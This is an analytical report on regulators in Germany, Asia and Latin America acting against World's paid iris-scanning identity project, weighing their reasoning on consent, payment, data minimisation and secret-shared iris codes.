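# Regulators against World's iris scanning in Asia and Latin America, and Alex Blania's response

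## What does World collect, and why did it grow in Asia and Latin America?

World photographs people's faces and irises to certify that each of them is a real and distinct human being. The certificate, World ID, lets its holder show a website or app that an account belongs to a person. Where local law allows, people who sign up also receive WLD, the project's cryptocurrency. The project launched as Worldcoin in July 2023 and changed its name in October 2024. Authorities in Hong Kong, Indonesia, Brazil and several other Asian and Latin American countries have ordered it to stop scanning, or to stop paying people to be scanned.

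Alex Blania is the chief executive of Tools for Humanity, the company that builds the scanning device, the Orb, and its app. According to *Paying for Iris Scans*, a critical analysis by Sherman (2025) for the privacy group EPIC, Blania founded the company in 2019 with Sam Altman, who also runs OpenAI. The World Foundation, a non-profit in the Cayman Islands, is legally responsible for most of the data. It became the "controller" on launch day, which in data protection law means that it decides why and how the project processes personal data. Tools for Humanity is the controller only for the app. For the rest it is a "processor", a contractor that must follow the Foundation's instructions. These roles come from the findings of BayLDA (2025), the data protection authority for private companies in Bavaria, where the Foundation has its only European subsidiary. Independent companies run many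 of the Orbs and earn WLD for it.

### One sign-up, step by step

BayLDA began investigating in April 2023 and inspected the project's German offices that September. Its December 2024 decision describes in detail how a registration worked.

A new user installs World App, which creates two linked cryptographic keys the first time it opens. The private key never leaves the phone, and the public key becomes the World ID if registration succeeds. The user then confirms that they are at least 18, accepts the terms and agrees to the processing of biometric data, which are body measurements that can tell one person from another. Nobody can register without agreeing to that processing. The app then shows a QR code, which the user holds up to an Orb.

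The Orb's software first checks that a live person is present and is not wearing a contact lens with a false iris pattern. Its cameras, which also record infrared light, then photograph the eyes. The device turns the pictures into an iris code using a modified version of the Daugman algorithm, a standard method in which a filter measures the texture of the iris point by point and records each result as 0 or 1. The code is 12,800 digits long, according to *The Orb's Eye* by Annett, Keagle and Giordano. The Orb signs the code digitally and sends it to the project's servers.

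There the system compares the newcomer's code with the codes from all earlier registrations. Two photographs of the same iris rarely produce the same string, so the system counts the positions at which two codes differ, a measure called the Hamming distance. The strings 10110 and 10011, for example, differ in two places out of five. Codes from the same person differ in fewer places than codes from different people. If the new code is close enough to an earlier one, the system treats the person as already registered and issues no World ID or tokens. Otherwise it keeps the new code, writes the public key to a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers hold in common) and pays out the WLD.

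From then on, the user can prove to an online service that their key is on the ledger without revealing which key it is, using a method called a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows the service only that the user is a registered human, although BayLDA noted that World itself always receives the user's IP address.

World checks both that a person is human and that they have not registered before. The Orb can do the first check by scanning the person in front of it, without keeping any data afterward. The second requires some record of everyone who has registered, so the project keeps a database of iris codes for comparison. This comparison also prevents one person from collecting the token grant repeatedly, but it makes deletion awkward. BayLDA gave the example of a service that blocks someone for breaking its rules. If that person could erase their iris code, they could register again as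 somebody new.

By April 2026, World ID checks could use a selfie or government ID instead of an iris scan, and each service chooses the level of verification it requires, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026).

### What the project changed in 2024

Under the original rules, users could let the project keep their photographs so that they wouldn't need a second visit to an Orb if the method for computing iris codes changed. The project withdrew that option in March 2024 (The Block, *Worldcoin seeks to empower users*, 2024). The images now go to the user's phone in an encrypted package. According to Worldcoin's *Understanding Personal Custody and its benefits* (2024), they pass through a temporary server that cannot decrypt them. Users could still choose to give the Foundation access to their images (FXStreet, *Worldcoin to end personal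 data storage*, 2024). Torpey's *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (2026) describes a later use of the copy on the phone, in a World product for Zoom calls that matches the Orb's picture against a live selfie and frames from the video.

In April 2024 the project began letting people delete their iris codes on request and checking ages in person, according to The Block's *Worldcoin iris codes can be deleted upon request* (2024).

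The larger change came in May, when the Worldcoin Foundation, as it was then called, announced that it had moved the iris codes to a system of "secure multi-party computation" and deleted the old ones. The technique lets several parties calculate a result together without any of them seeing all the inputs. The project splits each iris code into shares, which are strings of numbers that look random on their own. In a simplified version, the digit 1 might become 4 and 7, whose sum ends in 1. Someone who holds only the 4 learns nothing about the original digit, because the missing number could be any digit. Each party compares the newcomer's code with its own shares, and combining the partial results gives the Hamming distance.

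At first, a German subsidiary of Tools for Humanity and a German subsidiary of the Foundation split the computation, and both still received each newcomer's iris code in plain form to do their part. A second version used three servers, and the security firm Least Authority finished its audit report on it in November 2024 (*World*, 2024). In 2025 the project handed the servers to outsiders: the blockchain engineering firm Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean institute KAIST and a research centre at Berkeley. Neither the Foundation nor Tools for Humanity now runs one, according to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*.

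World calls the result anonymous. To support this, the Foundation told BayLDA that the project does not link an iris code to a name or a World ID, and that nobody can rebuild an iris from its code. It said outsiders cannot produce a matching code from an ordinary photograph because they lack the Orb and the proprietary software they would need. Once the codes exist only as shares, the Foundation said, it can no longer put them back together, and its contracts penalise any attempt. It also argued that the system never looks for a particular person and only checks that someone is a person who has not enrolled before.

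Users could delete their iris codes only from 2 April 2024 until 8 May, when the shares replaced the codes. The Foundation saw no duty to erase the shares because it did not consider them personal data.

### Why a regulator may still call it personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as information about an identified or identifiable person, and a person can be identifiable without a name. A fingerprint, for example, belongs to one person even if nobody knows that person's name. BayLDA applied the same reasoning to iris codes. The code singles out one person from all others, and the project uses it to decide whether to register and pay that person or turn them away. BayLDA considered it contradictory to process data in order to recognise people and then say that the data relates to nobody. Splitting the code did not help, because the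 project could still tell every registered person from every other, although doing so took more calculations.

BayLDA also doubted that the shares would stay separate. The two companies that held them in 2024 had to follow the Foundation's instructions, and both stored their shares in Amazon's cloud. The contracts set a penalty for merging shares, but the money would be owed to the Foundation, which could waive it. BayLDA therefore treated the shares as "pseudonymised" at most. Pseudonymised data can be linked to a person only with further information held elsewhere, and the GDPR still counts it as personal data.

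Damien Kieran, the chief privacy officer of Tools for Humanity, answered that the decision rested on processes the project had already abandoned, according to Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR, says German regulator*. That is partly right. BayLDA examined the old database and the two-party system, and accepted that its view of the shares might change if an independent third party held some of them on its own authority. Universities look more like such a party than a subsidiary does, though much depends on whether their contracts let them refuse an instruction. The argument from purpose is harder to answer, because the system still has to recognise anyone who comes back, however many servers it uses.

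The decision ordered the Foundation to erase European users' codes, if it still held any, along with their shares, and to give users a way to have their data deleted. The company told the authority it would appeal, according to BayLDA's *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024).

### Consent, and what payment does to it

An organisation needs a legal ground to process personal data. For biometric data the usual ground is consent, which is valid only if a person gives it freely, for a specific purpose, knowing what it involves. Under the GDPR people can also withdraw consent, and it must be explicit for biometric data used to identify someone. The rule is stricter for such data because people can replace a leaked password but not an iris, and the same iris could identify them in any other database that holds it.

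World's consent form covered only the creation of a user's iris code and its comparison with earlier ones. To keep the code and check new users against it, the Foundation relied on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that allows processing without consent when the reasons for it outweigh the interests of the person concerned. The Foundation likened this to biometric access control at a secure building and said that a consent-based system would defeat the purpose of World ID. BayLDA disagreed and required explicit consent for the storage too.

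The tokens also raise the question of whether people who are paid to agree do so freely. Sherman argues that a payment puts the most pressure on those who need it, so poor people cannot afford to refuse a scan as well-off people can. The counter-argument is that people do many things only because they are paid, and the law usually treats those choices as free. But data protection law sets a stricter standard for free consent than contract law does, and regulators have had to decide how large a payment it allows.

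Kenya was the first country to suspend the project. Its interior ministry did so in August 2023, when over 350,000 Kenyans had signed up for 25 WLD tokens each, according to Meyer (2023), in *Kenya becomes the first country to suspend Sam Altman’s Worldcoin A.I.-crypto scheme*. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the biometric data deleted because, as Torpey reports, the tokens had induced people to consent. Spain and Portugal halted data collection in March 2024. The Spanish authority objected that the project informed people poorly, scanned minors and gave people no way to withdraw consent. Spain's National Court upheld the suspension, according to the law firm Letslaw.

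### Where the users are

Biometric Update's *Worldcoin reaches 500K Argentinians with digital ID verified at an Orb* reported that almost 3 million people had verified themselves at an Orb by January 2024, 500,000 of them in Argentina. La Nación's *“Soy muy fan del gobierno argentino”, dice el hombre detrás de Worldcoin* reported that Argentina had 2.2 million by October, more than any other country and about a third of all World IDs by the company's account. That share is consistent with the worldwide total of over 6.9 million in BTW Media's *Sam Altman's World Network pushes iris scans for digital IDs*. On these figures, Argentina accounted for roughly two fifths of the project's growth in those nine months.

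The worldwide count of verified people passed 10 million in January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks*. By February 2026 it had passed 17 million, and the app had nearly 40 million users, Biometric Update reported. Country totals are scarcer and older. The project held the iris records of about 500,000 people in Indonesia in May 2025, according to Biometric Update. In June 2025 it opened in Taiwan and had 53 Orbs in Thailand, with more planned for 18 branches of a computer chain, according to Biometric Update's *World proof of personhood scheme launches in Taiwan, expands in Thailand*.

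Americans could not claim WLD during most of this growth because the project withheld the token from the United States until 30 April 2025 over legal risk (Weiss, 2025, *Americans can finally scan their eyeballs for crypto in return*). Spain and Portugal were closed as well, so the project had to look elsewhere for places where it could both scan people and pay them.

The payment was worth having. Argentines received 25 WLD, which Blania says is not compensation. Those tokens were worth $60 at the October 2024 price of $2.40 reported by La Nación, and further payments followed over the next months. At the $7.74 that FXStreet recorded on 22 March 2024, 25 tokens were worth about $194. By October 2026, WLD was around 95% below its peak, according to Torpey.

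It is less certain how much of the growth the money explains. Vallon (2025), in *Silently, the World project (formerly Worldcoin) continues to expand its global reach*, credits a massive incentive strategy and finds that the project still struggles to win people over outside developing countries. Blania has pointed to Argentina's familiarity with cryptocurrency. La Nación's reporting gives some support to both explanations. It found that many Argentines joined only for the tokens, yet most went on using the app to send money, reinvest or store value, in a country that leads the region in holding dollar-linked cryptocurrency. The two explanations are hard to separate because people who already save in digital dollars also know how to turn 25 tokens into cash. The company also worked to expand in the region, choosing Buenos Aires and Mexico for its first permanent shops worldwide and letting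 Argentines order an Orb to their door through the delivery app Rappi.

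## Why did Hong Kong, Indonesia and other Asian countries act against World?

Authorities in five Asian jurisdictions acted against World between May 2024 and November 2025. Hong Kong, Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand stopped the scanning, while South Korea fined the project but let it continue. Hong Kong objected to the scan and to how little the project told people about it. Indonesia first acted over a company registration, and the Philippines and Thailand objected to paying people for scans.

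### What Hong Kong's inspectors found

Ada Chung Lai-ling heads Hong Kong's Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD). Her staff began visiting World's scanning sites undercover in December 2023, and in January 2024 she opened an investigation on her own initiative. After ten undercover visits to six sites, her staff entered all six with court warrants on 31 January. Chung published her conclusions on 22 May 2024 in PCPD's *The Operation of the Worldcoin Project in Hong Kong*. The project confirmed to her office that it had scanned 8,302 people in the city.

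Most of the breaches Chung found concerned how World signed people up in person. The data protection principles in Hong Kong's privacy ordinance require organisations to collect data fairly. World's privacy notice and biometric consent form had no Chinese version at the time. Orb operators did not explain the documents, check that people understood them, mention the risks of handing over biometric data or answer questions. They also did not check that people were at least 18. Chung concluded that people could not make an informed choice or give "a real consent". She also found that World had not clearly told people why it wanted their data, who might receive it, whether they had to supply it, or how they could see and correct it.

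Chung mentioned the tokens in this part of her reasoning because people had to be scanned before they could receive something of monetary value. But she did not say that payment alone makes consent invalid. She said much more about what people didn't know when they agreed.

Chung found two further breaches in what happened after the scan. The project could keep face and iris images for up to ten years to train the AI models it used for verification, which Chung thought was far too long for such sensitive data. (In March 2024, two months before she published, the project had stopped offering people the option of leaving their images with it.) According to the consent form, the system might also wrongly identify a new user as someone who had already signed up, but the project gave people no way to report the mistake. Chung held that this breached people's right to see and correct their data,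 though she did not include it among the breaches on which she based her order.

The enforcement notice required the Worldcoin Foundation to stop scanning and collecting face and iris images in Hong Kong. As Chung's office described it, the notice did not require the Foundation to delete the data of the 8,302 people already scanned. Chung asked the public to report any site still operating, according to PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner’s Office Finds that the Operation of the Worldcoin Project* (2024).

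### Did World need the images at all?

Chung's most far-reaching finding was that the face and iris images were unnecessary. World could fix other faults by translating a form or hiring better staff, but it could fix this one only by giving up the scan.

The ordinance allows an organisation to collect data that is "adequate but not excessive" for its purpose, so whether the project collected too much depends on how its purpose is described. Chung took the purpose to be verifying that participants were human. She reasoned that the Orb operators could see this because they were standing in front of the participants, so the project did not need face images. She added that there were less intrusive ways to verify people, and concluded that both the face and the iris images were excessive.

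An operator can see that the person at the counter is human, but World also checks whether that person has signed up before, which an operator cannot see. Without comparing irises, the project would have issued six World IDs to someone who visited all six Hong Kong premises, even if every operator truthfully reported a human being. Chung knew that the system looked for repeat sign-ups, because she quoted the consent form's warning about false matches, but she did not discuss repeat sign-ups when she considered necessity.

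Her argument is stronger for the face images, since the system recognises returning users by their irises. But even for face images, it assumes that the operators are honest, and those who earn WLD from the scans have a reason not to check carefully.

Chung referred to less intrusive alternatives, which could have supported a better argument, but she did not name any. An identity card number would catch a second sign-up within Hong Kong. But it would also tie the account to a name, which World says it wants to avoid, and it would miss someone who registered again with another country's documents. World has since begun to accept selfies and government ID for some checks, so even by its own standards not every service needs an iris scan. A regulator could fairly ask whether a permanent record of people's irises is proportionate to the aim of preventing every duplicate worldwide, and the presence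 of an operator doesn't settle that.

The Philippine privacy regulator's reasoning in 2025 was the same and had the same gap. According to BitPinas' *Why the NPC Ordered World to Stop Iris Scans in PH*, the regulator suggested that a person's physical presence at registration could show that they were not a bot.

The Foundation replied that the authorities had overlooked its privacy technology. This objection has some merit, since Chung's published findings do not discuss the system of secret shares that had replaced the stored iris codes earlier in May 2024, and her staff had made their visits months before that. The technology is relevant to her concern that leaked biometric data could do grave harm, but not to whether Cantonese speakers could read the consent form or whether anyone asked their age.

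### Indonesia began with the certificate

Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi) acted a year later and on different grounds. Crowds had formed at scanning sites, including pensioners, online taxi drivers and stay-at-home mothers. They reportedly received between 100,000 and 800,000 rupiah each (about $6 to $48), according to The Jakarta Post's *World ID eye scanning project highlights digital illiteracy regulatory lapses* (2025). On 4 May 2025, the ministry suspended World's registration certificate after the public reported suspicious activity.

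Any company that runs a digital platform in Indonesia must register with the state as an "electronic system operator" and hold a registration certificate. The ministry's preliminary search showed that PT Terang Bulan Abadi, the local company operating World ID, had never registered. The service was using a certificate that belonged to another local company, PT Sandina Abadi Nusantara. Infobanknews' *Komdigi suspends Worldcoin license two companies called for clarification* (2025) and the state news agency Antara reported that Alexander Sabar, the ministry's director general for digital supervision, summoned both companies to explain. The Jakarta Post described the suspended certificate as PT Terang Bulan Abadi's own, which contradicts the ministry's account.

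The first ground therefore concerned registration and had nothing to do with consent. It was also less clear than it first seemed, because on 9 May Sabar said that World App did have a valid certificate, which brought it under the ministry's supervision, according to the Indonesian National Police's *World App Has Collected Retinal Data Since 2021* (2025). He may have meant the certificate in PT Sandina Abadi Nusantara's name. In that case, World's fault was operating through one company on another's registration, which seems like a problem that paperwork could fix.

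The ministry was clearly worried about more than paperwork, though. Sabar had called the suspension a preventive measure against risks to the public. In talks with Tools for Humanity, officials asked how World ID related to Indonesia's digital identity system and how the company protected biometric data. They were already considering whether to order the deletion of the iris records of about 500,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Regulator presses TFH for details on World biometric data collection in Indonesia*.

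Adrian Ludwig, the company's chief information security officer, and Wafa Taftazani, its general manager for Indonesia, said that the app met global privacy standards. But on 16 June the ministry announced that a technical audit had found that the documents, systems and procedures of Tools for Humanity and PT Sandina Abadi Nusantara did not comply with Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Law, according to Investortrust's *Sanctions Remain, Indonesia Blocks World App Over Ongoing Privacy Breaches* (2025). The ministry also maintained its original complaint that Tools for Humanity had failed to meet its basic duties as a registered operator.

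Sabar also raised an ethical objection. His ministry had received reports that the company targeted vulnerable people, including children, the elderly, people with disabilities and people in remote areas with little access to information. The reports about children cast doubt on the in-person age checks World introduced in April 2024, but they do not prove that the checks failed, because the ministry was looking at sign-ups going back to 2021.

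The ministry kept the suspension in place and set four conditions, according to *Indonesia Suspends World ID Platform, Demand Deletion of Indonesian Iris Data* (Raidi, 2025). The companies had to stop all scanning and processing of iris data, including data they had already hashed (converted into a scrambled string). They had to delete Indonesian users' iris codes and other encrypted biometric data from the users' devices. They also had to reform their security and procedures so that they would never process a child's data, and comply with every national regulation before they could reopen.

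World keeps a user's photographs on the phone, but it holds the data for comparing irises as shares on outside servers. If the deletion order's wording about devices is read narrowly, the order might not cover those shares. The ban on processing hashed data probably covers them, since World uses them each time it checks a new user. If World stopped comparing new users with its Indonesian users, any of those half a million people could register again in another country without being detected.

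### South Korea fined World and let it continue

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission had already dealt with faults similar to those in Hong Kong, but chose a milder remedy. It began investigating in February 2024, after media reports that the project was collecting biometric information without consent in return for cryptocurrency. In South Korea, 93,463 people had installed World App and 29,991 had had their irises scanned, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Collection and Use of 'Sensitive Information' Iris Codes*. On 25 September 2024 the commission imposed fines totalling 1.104 billion won (about $830,000) and issued corrective orders and recommendations.

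The Foundation was fined 725 million won and Tools for Humanity 379 million. The project had failed to notify users properly about the collection, get their consent for handling sensitive information and tell them that their data was going abroad, according to the law firm Cha & Kwon's *Personal Information Protection Commision Fined And Issued A Corrective Order On WorldCoin* (2024). It had also failed to explain why it collected iris data and how long it would keep it. The biometric consent form had no Korean translation until 22 March 2024, according to The Block's *South Korea fines Worldcoin and Tools For Humanity for data privacy violations*. That was about a month after the investigation began. In Hong Kong, too, a Chinese privacy notice appeared only after the raids, and Chung said she had no evidence that it was adequate.

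South Korea's commission did not ban the scanning, according to Coinspeaker's *Worldcoin and Tools for Humanity Fined $830K by South Korea* (2024). It didn't need to, because a company can meet its objections by translating a form, naming the countries to which it sends data and asking for consent properly, without changing what the Orb does. Chung had gone further and held that the images themselves were excessive, which a better form could not fix.

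The fine came to about $28 for each person scanned. That is less than half of what the 25-token grant in Argentina was worth a few weeks later, so the fine gave World little reason to leave the country.

Three weeks before the decision, Damien Kieran of Tools for Humanity told a press conference in Seoul that the company complied with Korean privacy law, used iris data only to tell real people from chatbots and had technical safeguards in place, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Worldcoin "Iris Data Used Only for Human Verification... Complying with Korean Laws"* (2024). After the fine, the company welcomed the announcement and said it had since remedied the "weaknesses" that the commission identified. Both statements can be true if Kieran was speaking only about the company's practice in September, but they give different impressions of the months before, when almost 30,000 people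 had their eyes scanned.

### The Philippines: consent under "undue influence"

The National Privacy Commission of the Philippines made payment central to its case against Tools for Humanity. On 8 October 2025 it announced a cease-and-desist order on four grounds: consent made invalid by undue influence, lack of transparency, excessive collection of biometric data and a risk of grave and irreparable injury, according to BusinessWorld's *Tools for Humanity asked to stop operations*. The commission held that offering people an incentive, in this case money, to submit to an iris scan was itself undue influence, according to GMA News' *NPC orders Tools for Humanity to stop operations over data privacy concerns*.

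The 66-page order, dated 23 September, relies partly on sworn statements from users. One user said they registered only because of "the promise that I would get money or an incentive". According to BitPinas's summary, the commission concluded that the tokens created "undue financial pressure", so people had not consented freely.

The user's statement shows why that person signed up, but not that they felt unable to refuse. The commission also found that the project showed people a 29-page technical privacy notice just before the scan, and the user's statement makes that finding more serious. Someone who has come for the money is unlikely to read 29 pages in front of the Orb, and the project had little reason to expect it.

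The commission also doubted the company's claims about deletion. Tools for Humanity said the Orb erased biometric data within seconds, but the commission found that it had offered no technical proof. A consent form allowed the project to keep "Image Data" for up to ten years, the same period that had troubled Chung. The clause may have dated from before March 2024, when the project stopped storing images, but users who read the form would still have thought the project could keep their pictures. According to *Philippines orders halt to biometric data collection by Global Identity Platform*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the commission also found that the project had no mechanism to ensure deletion when people withdrew their consent.

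The order took effect immediately. It required Tools for Humanity to stop all Orb scans, remove World App from Philippine app stores and stop transferring the data it had already collected. The commission justified this by saying that biometric data is permanent.

Ryuji Wolf, who represents World's local operator, called the order a "surprising reversal" and tied it to a change in the commission's leadership. The company had spent a year on compliance and invested heavily in the country, according to the Daily Tribune's *Tech firm to appeal NPC privacy order* (2025). The head of the Department of Information and Communications Technology wanted the project to continue, as reported in BitPinas' *DICT, Tools for Humanity React to NPC Order* (2025).

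A change of leadership might explain the timing, but it does not rebut the findings. Wolf came closer to addressing them by saying that the system does not identify individuals and that "we don't store, sell, or purchase biometric data". BayLDA, the Bavarian data protection authority, had rejected the same argument ten months earlier. In October 2025 the company was preparing a motion asking the commission to reconsider its decision.

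### Thailand: from privacy order to criminal inquiry

Thailand's case involved the most people of any in Asia. On 24 November 2025 the Personal Data Protection Committee ordered the scanning to stop and the data of 1.2 million people to be deleted. Together with the half million in Indonesia, they equal about a tenth of the verified people World counted in February 2026.

The orders named TIDC Worldverse, the company that represents Tools for Humanity in Thailand. The committee's secretary-general said the orders were meant to guard against leaks and illegal use, and that the deletion order was also meant to prevent possible illegal transfers abroad, according to a Bangkok Post report reproduced in Dissent's *Thailand’s PDPC tells firm to halt iris scan service* (2025). The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (2025) reports that the regulator found both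 the collection and the payments broke the Personal Data Protection Act. Officials also described the consent as unlawful, according to The Nation's *Thailand orders halt to iris-scan crypto scheme, deletes 1.2m biometric records* (2025).

Thailand's Department of Special Investigation, a criminal investigation agency, gave fuller reasoning after the privacy regulator referred the case to it. Experts had confirmed that iris data is sensitive, so Thai law requires explicit and clear consent before anyone collects it. The investigators found evidence that most participants came for the WLD and either misunderstood the consent they were giving or did not know that the law required it. They thought the request for consent might have been vague or distorted, according to the department's *MOJ, MDES, and DSI updated on the case of World Coin* (2026). This combines the Philippine objection with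 Hong Kong's. A clearer form could address the misunderstanding, but addressing the objection to payment would require World to stop paying people.

Tools for Humanity paused its Thai operations, a spokesperson confirmed to DL News. It also planned to challenge the decision in court, according to Biometric Update's *Thailand shuts down World iris scanning operation, orders deletion of biometrics*. World says it does not link iris codes to names and that its shares are not personal data, but to obey the deletion order it would have to identify and erase the shares that came from 1.2 million Thais.

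By 30 January 2026 the inquiry had expanded well beyond data protection. The Department of Special Investigation had opened a special case over a possible violation of the Computer Crimes Act and reported irregularities in how the project managed and distributed cryptocurrency from abroad. It also linked the companies behind the project to a memorandum of understanding between Thailand's digital ministry and an investment vehicle called Prime Opportunity Fund VCC. The ministry said the memorandum's terms had not been kept and gave its evidence to the investigators. No court has tested these allegations. If the investigators find that officials took part in wrongdoing, the case will go to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

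## Why did Brazil ban payment for iris scans, and what did its neighbours do?

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, banned World from paying people for iris scans. The order is a preventive measure, which averts harm while an inspection continues and does not decide whether World broke the law. Unlike the Philippine and Thai regulators, the ANPD still let World scan people who agreed to it without payment. World spent the first half of 2025 proposing ways to keep some kind of reward.

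World grew much faster in São Paulo than in Indonesia, where it took about four years to reach half a million people. Scanning in São Paulo began in November 2024, and by February 2025 at least 400,000 residents had taken part, by the company's own count. Global Voices' *I sold my iris; now what?* (2025) reports that online posts offered people about 600 reais ($105) in cryptocurrency to take part.

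### The January order and the appeal

The ANPD opened its inspection on 11 November 2024. On 23 January 2025 its head of inspection ordered World to stop giving WLD, or any other compensation, for any World ID created by scanning an iris in Brazil.

Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, requires consent to be free, informed and unambiguous, and sets a higher standard for sensitive data such as an iris scan. The inspection staff reasoned that payment strongly influences a person's decision to hand over data, especially if that person is poor or otherwise vulnerable, and so makes their consent less free. The staff also worried that people could not undo the processing. They did not have to prove that anyone's consent was invalid, because the ANPD's rules allow a preventive measure where there is a potential risk to people.

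The company replied that it followed all Brazilian laws. It blamed inaccurate reports and social media activity for giving the ANPD false information, according to Mercado&Consumo's *ANPD suspende coleta de íris em troca de criptomoedas por startup*. On 27 January it appealed, arguing that people consented freely and knew what they were agreeing to, and that no serious or irreparable harm justified an emergency order. The head of inspection suspended the order until the appeal was decided, so World could keep paying people into February.

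The ANPD's board decides such cases by written vote. One director sets out the reasoning and the others agree or dissent. Miriam Wimmer wrote the vote on the appeal, and all three of her colleagues agreed with her on 10 February, according to ANPD's *Ata de Circuito Deliberativo nº 3/2025* (2025). Her colleague Sabbat (2025) later quoted her reasoning at length in *Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD*.

Wimmer held that World was interfering with people's decisions by offering money. For many users, the money was the main or only reason to take part, so they paid little attention to the risks or even to what the scan was for. People with urgent financial needs could feel compelled to agree. She argued that this pressure increases with poverty, until an apparent incentive decides whether a person exercises a fundamental right. She also doubted that the consent was informed, because many users did not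 seem to know that World was using their data to build a global digital identity. This strengthened her view that they had consented only for the money.

Only part of this argument depends on poverty. Débora, a 51-year-old from eastern São Paulo, told Global Voices she saw the scan as a chance to start investing in cryptocurrencies. She was describing an investment rather than a need, so Wimmer's point about compulsion may not apply to her, though the point about inattention might. The ban covers everyone, rich or poor. That is easier to defend as a precaution than as a finding about 400,000 people, and a rule that let only better-off Brazilians collect tokens would be hard to run.

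Sabbat noted that the scanning sites were concentrated in outlying districts and places where many low-income people pass through, and that media coverage advertised the chance to earn money from scans. It is not obvious why World would have chosen those places if it mainly wanted users who cared about proof of personhood, though busy sites also suit any company that needs to sign up many people quickly.

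The company had asked for 45 more days to change its app. According to BitNotícias, the board refused, saying World could stop the payments in other ways, such as postponing new appointments. The company then paused its operations. On 19 February the head of inspection found that it had complied with the measure on time.

### Moving the reward and changing the legal basis

On 6 March the company told the ANPD that it intended to resume on 25 March. It had made four changes and wanted the board to recognise that the preventive measure no longer served a purpose. *Voto nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD* (Miola, 2025) sets out the proposal and the board's reasons for refusing it.

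Under two of the changes, Brazilians would see the project's websites in Portuguese by default, and a small program inside World App would explain the service and its use of personal data. Miola welcomed both, but neither directly concerned the payment.

The other two concerned the reward. Staff at scanning sites would stop giving information about the tokens or help with them. Users who wanted WLD would have to install a separate mini-app, which would release the tokens gradually and only as people used the service. The company wanted to show that the tokens rewarded people for using the app and were not payment for their data.

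Miola answered that users would still be paid. The board had ordered the company to suspend the compensation, and adding "a layer of distance" between the scan and the money did not suspend it. He also reminded the company that it had said in its appeal that it could stop paying Brazilians within about 45 days without endangering its operations.

The company had some reason to think the mini-app might be acceptable. Miola acknowledged that the ANPD's staff had discussed such changes in an earlier technical note, though only as a stopgap until World found a way to end the payments. But the board had since required the payments to end. A newcomer who had heard about the tokens from a neighbour would still have known that a scan led to them, however many steps came between. If World's staff said nothing about the tokens, that person might even have been less well informed about the terms.

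The company went further in its second request, asking to replace consent with another legal ground in the LGPD, which permits the processing of sensitive data to prevent fraud and protect people when electronic systems identify or authenticate them. If the ANPD had agreed, World would no longer have needed consent, so it would not have mattered whether payment undermined it. Users could also have lost the right to end the processing by withdrawing consent. The Foundation had already tried something similar in Germany.

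The company said the LGPD lets the organisation that controls the data choose the legal basis. It also said the preventive measure was itself an important change of circumstances, because the company could no longer use consent in a way that fitted its strategy.

Miola accepted that the organisation makes the first choice of legal basis, but not that it can choose any basis it likes. The choice has to follow from the kind of data, what the organisation does with it and why, and none of these had changed. The board had said only that payment might make the consent invalid, not that consent was the wrong basis, and World could fix that by ceasing to pay. Miola wrote that if the company's strategy did not fit the conditions for valid consent, the strategy had to change.

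This seems right. If the company's argument held, any firm ordered to stop obtaining consent improperly could cite the order as a reason to stop asking for consent.

In the same petition, the company also said it was convinced that consent was "the most protective legal basis" for the people concerned. Miola took this as an admission that switching away from consent would leave them with less protection. He agreed with the inspection staff that the move looked like an attempt to evade the order. He did not decide whether fraud prevention could ever justify the scans, so a company that relied on that argument from the start could still make it. World could say that catching second registrations is a form of fraud prevention, but it would also have to explain how this protects the person being scanned.

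The ANPD's *Ata de Circuito Deliberativo nº 10/2025* (2025) records that all four directors voted to refuse the request on 24 March, the day before the planned restart. They set a fine of R$50,000 (about $8,800) for each day World scanned irises on the terms it had proposed. The ANPD's rules cap such fines at R$50 million per infringement, which this one would reach after 1,000 days.

The fine was small compared with what World had been paying people. Paying R$600 each to 400,000 people over at most four months comes to at least R$2 million a day. Miola took the amount of the fine from a court precedent and said that the ANPD could raise it if it proved too low.

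### Paying only for referrals

The company's third proposal, dated 26 May, came closer to succeeding. It returned to consent as the legal basis and dropped the grant for being scanned. Instead, World would reward users for recruiting others, as it already did in many countries. A verified user would install a mini-app called "Invites" and send friends a numeric code containing no personal data. If a friend was then scanned, the sender would receive WLD.

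Suppose A has her iris scanned and receives nothing. After 24 hours the app lets her send invitations, and she invites B. When B has his iris scanned, he also receives nothing, but World then pays A.

The ANPD's inspection staff thought that this complied with the order. They were looking for a direct link between a person's consent and that person's payment, and the scheme appeared to remove it. A earns nothing from her own scan, and World pays her long after she has consented to it. B agrees to a scan that earns money for someone else.

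Sabbat, who wrote the board's vote, argued that World pays one person only because another has handed over biometric data, so each payment still depends on a new scan. He wrote that the change was one of form and not of substance. He criticised the staff for examining only the link between scan and payment, and not whether the whole model still put improper pressure on people to consent.

The order's wording supports his reading. It suspended compensation "for any World ID" created from an iris scan in Brazil, without specifying the recipient, and A's reward is compensation for B's World ID. But the staff's reading fits better with the original reason for the order, which was that money distorts the decision of the person who takes it.

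Sabbat was less clear about whose consent the referral payment would distort, though his example suggests an answer. B's scan earns him nothing that day, but 24 hours later he can invite C and be paid for C's scan. Nobody can earn referral money without first being scanned, so the prospect of that money could still draw in people who need it. B might also find it harder to refuse A, a friend or relative who stands to gain, than a stranger at a counter. But the link between being scanned and being paid is weaker than before, because B has to find someone else who is willing, and a person who needs money today may not think a possible payment next week is worth an iris scan.

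Sabbat conceded that ride-hailing and financial companies run similar referral schemes, but argued that someone who joins a transport app through a friend gets a ride, whereas World's scheme made the biometric data itself the object of the transaction. World would dispute this, since it regards World ID as a useful service. Sabbat's argument is stronger if many of the people scanned did not know what the ID was for, which Wimmer had found likely. Sabbat added that the LGPD protects biometric data more strictly than the data ride-hailing and financial companies usually collect, and lets the ANPD restrict the sharing of sensitive data for profit.

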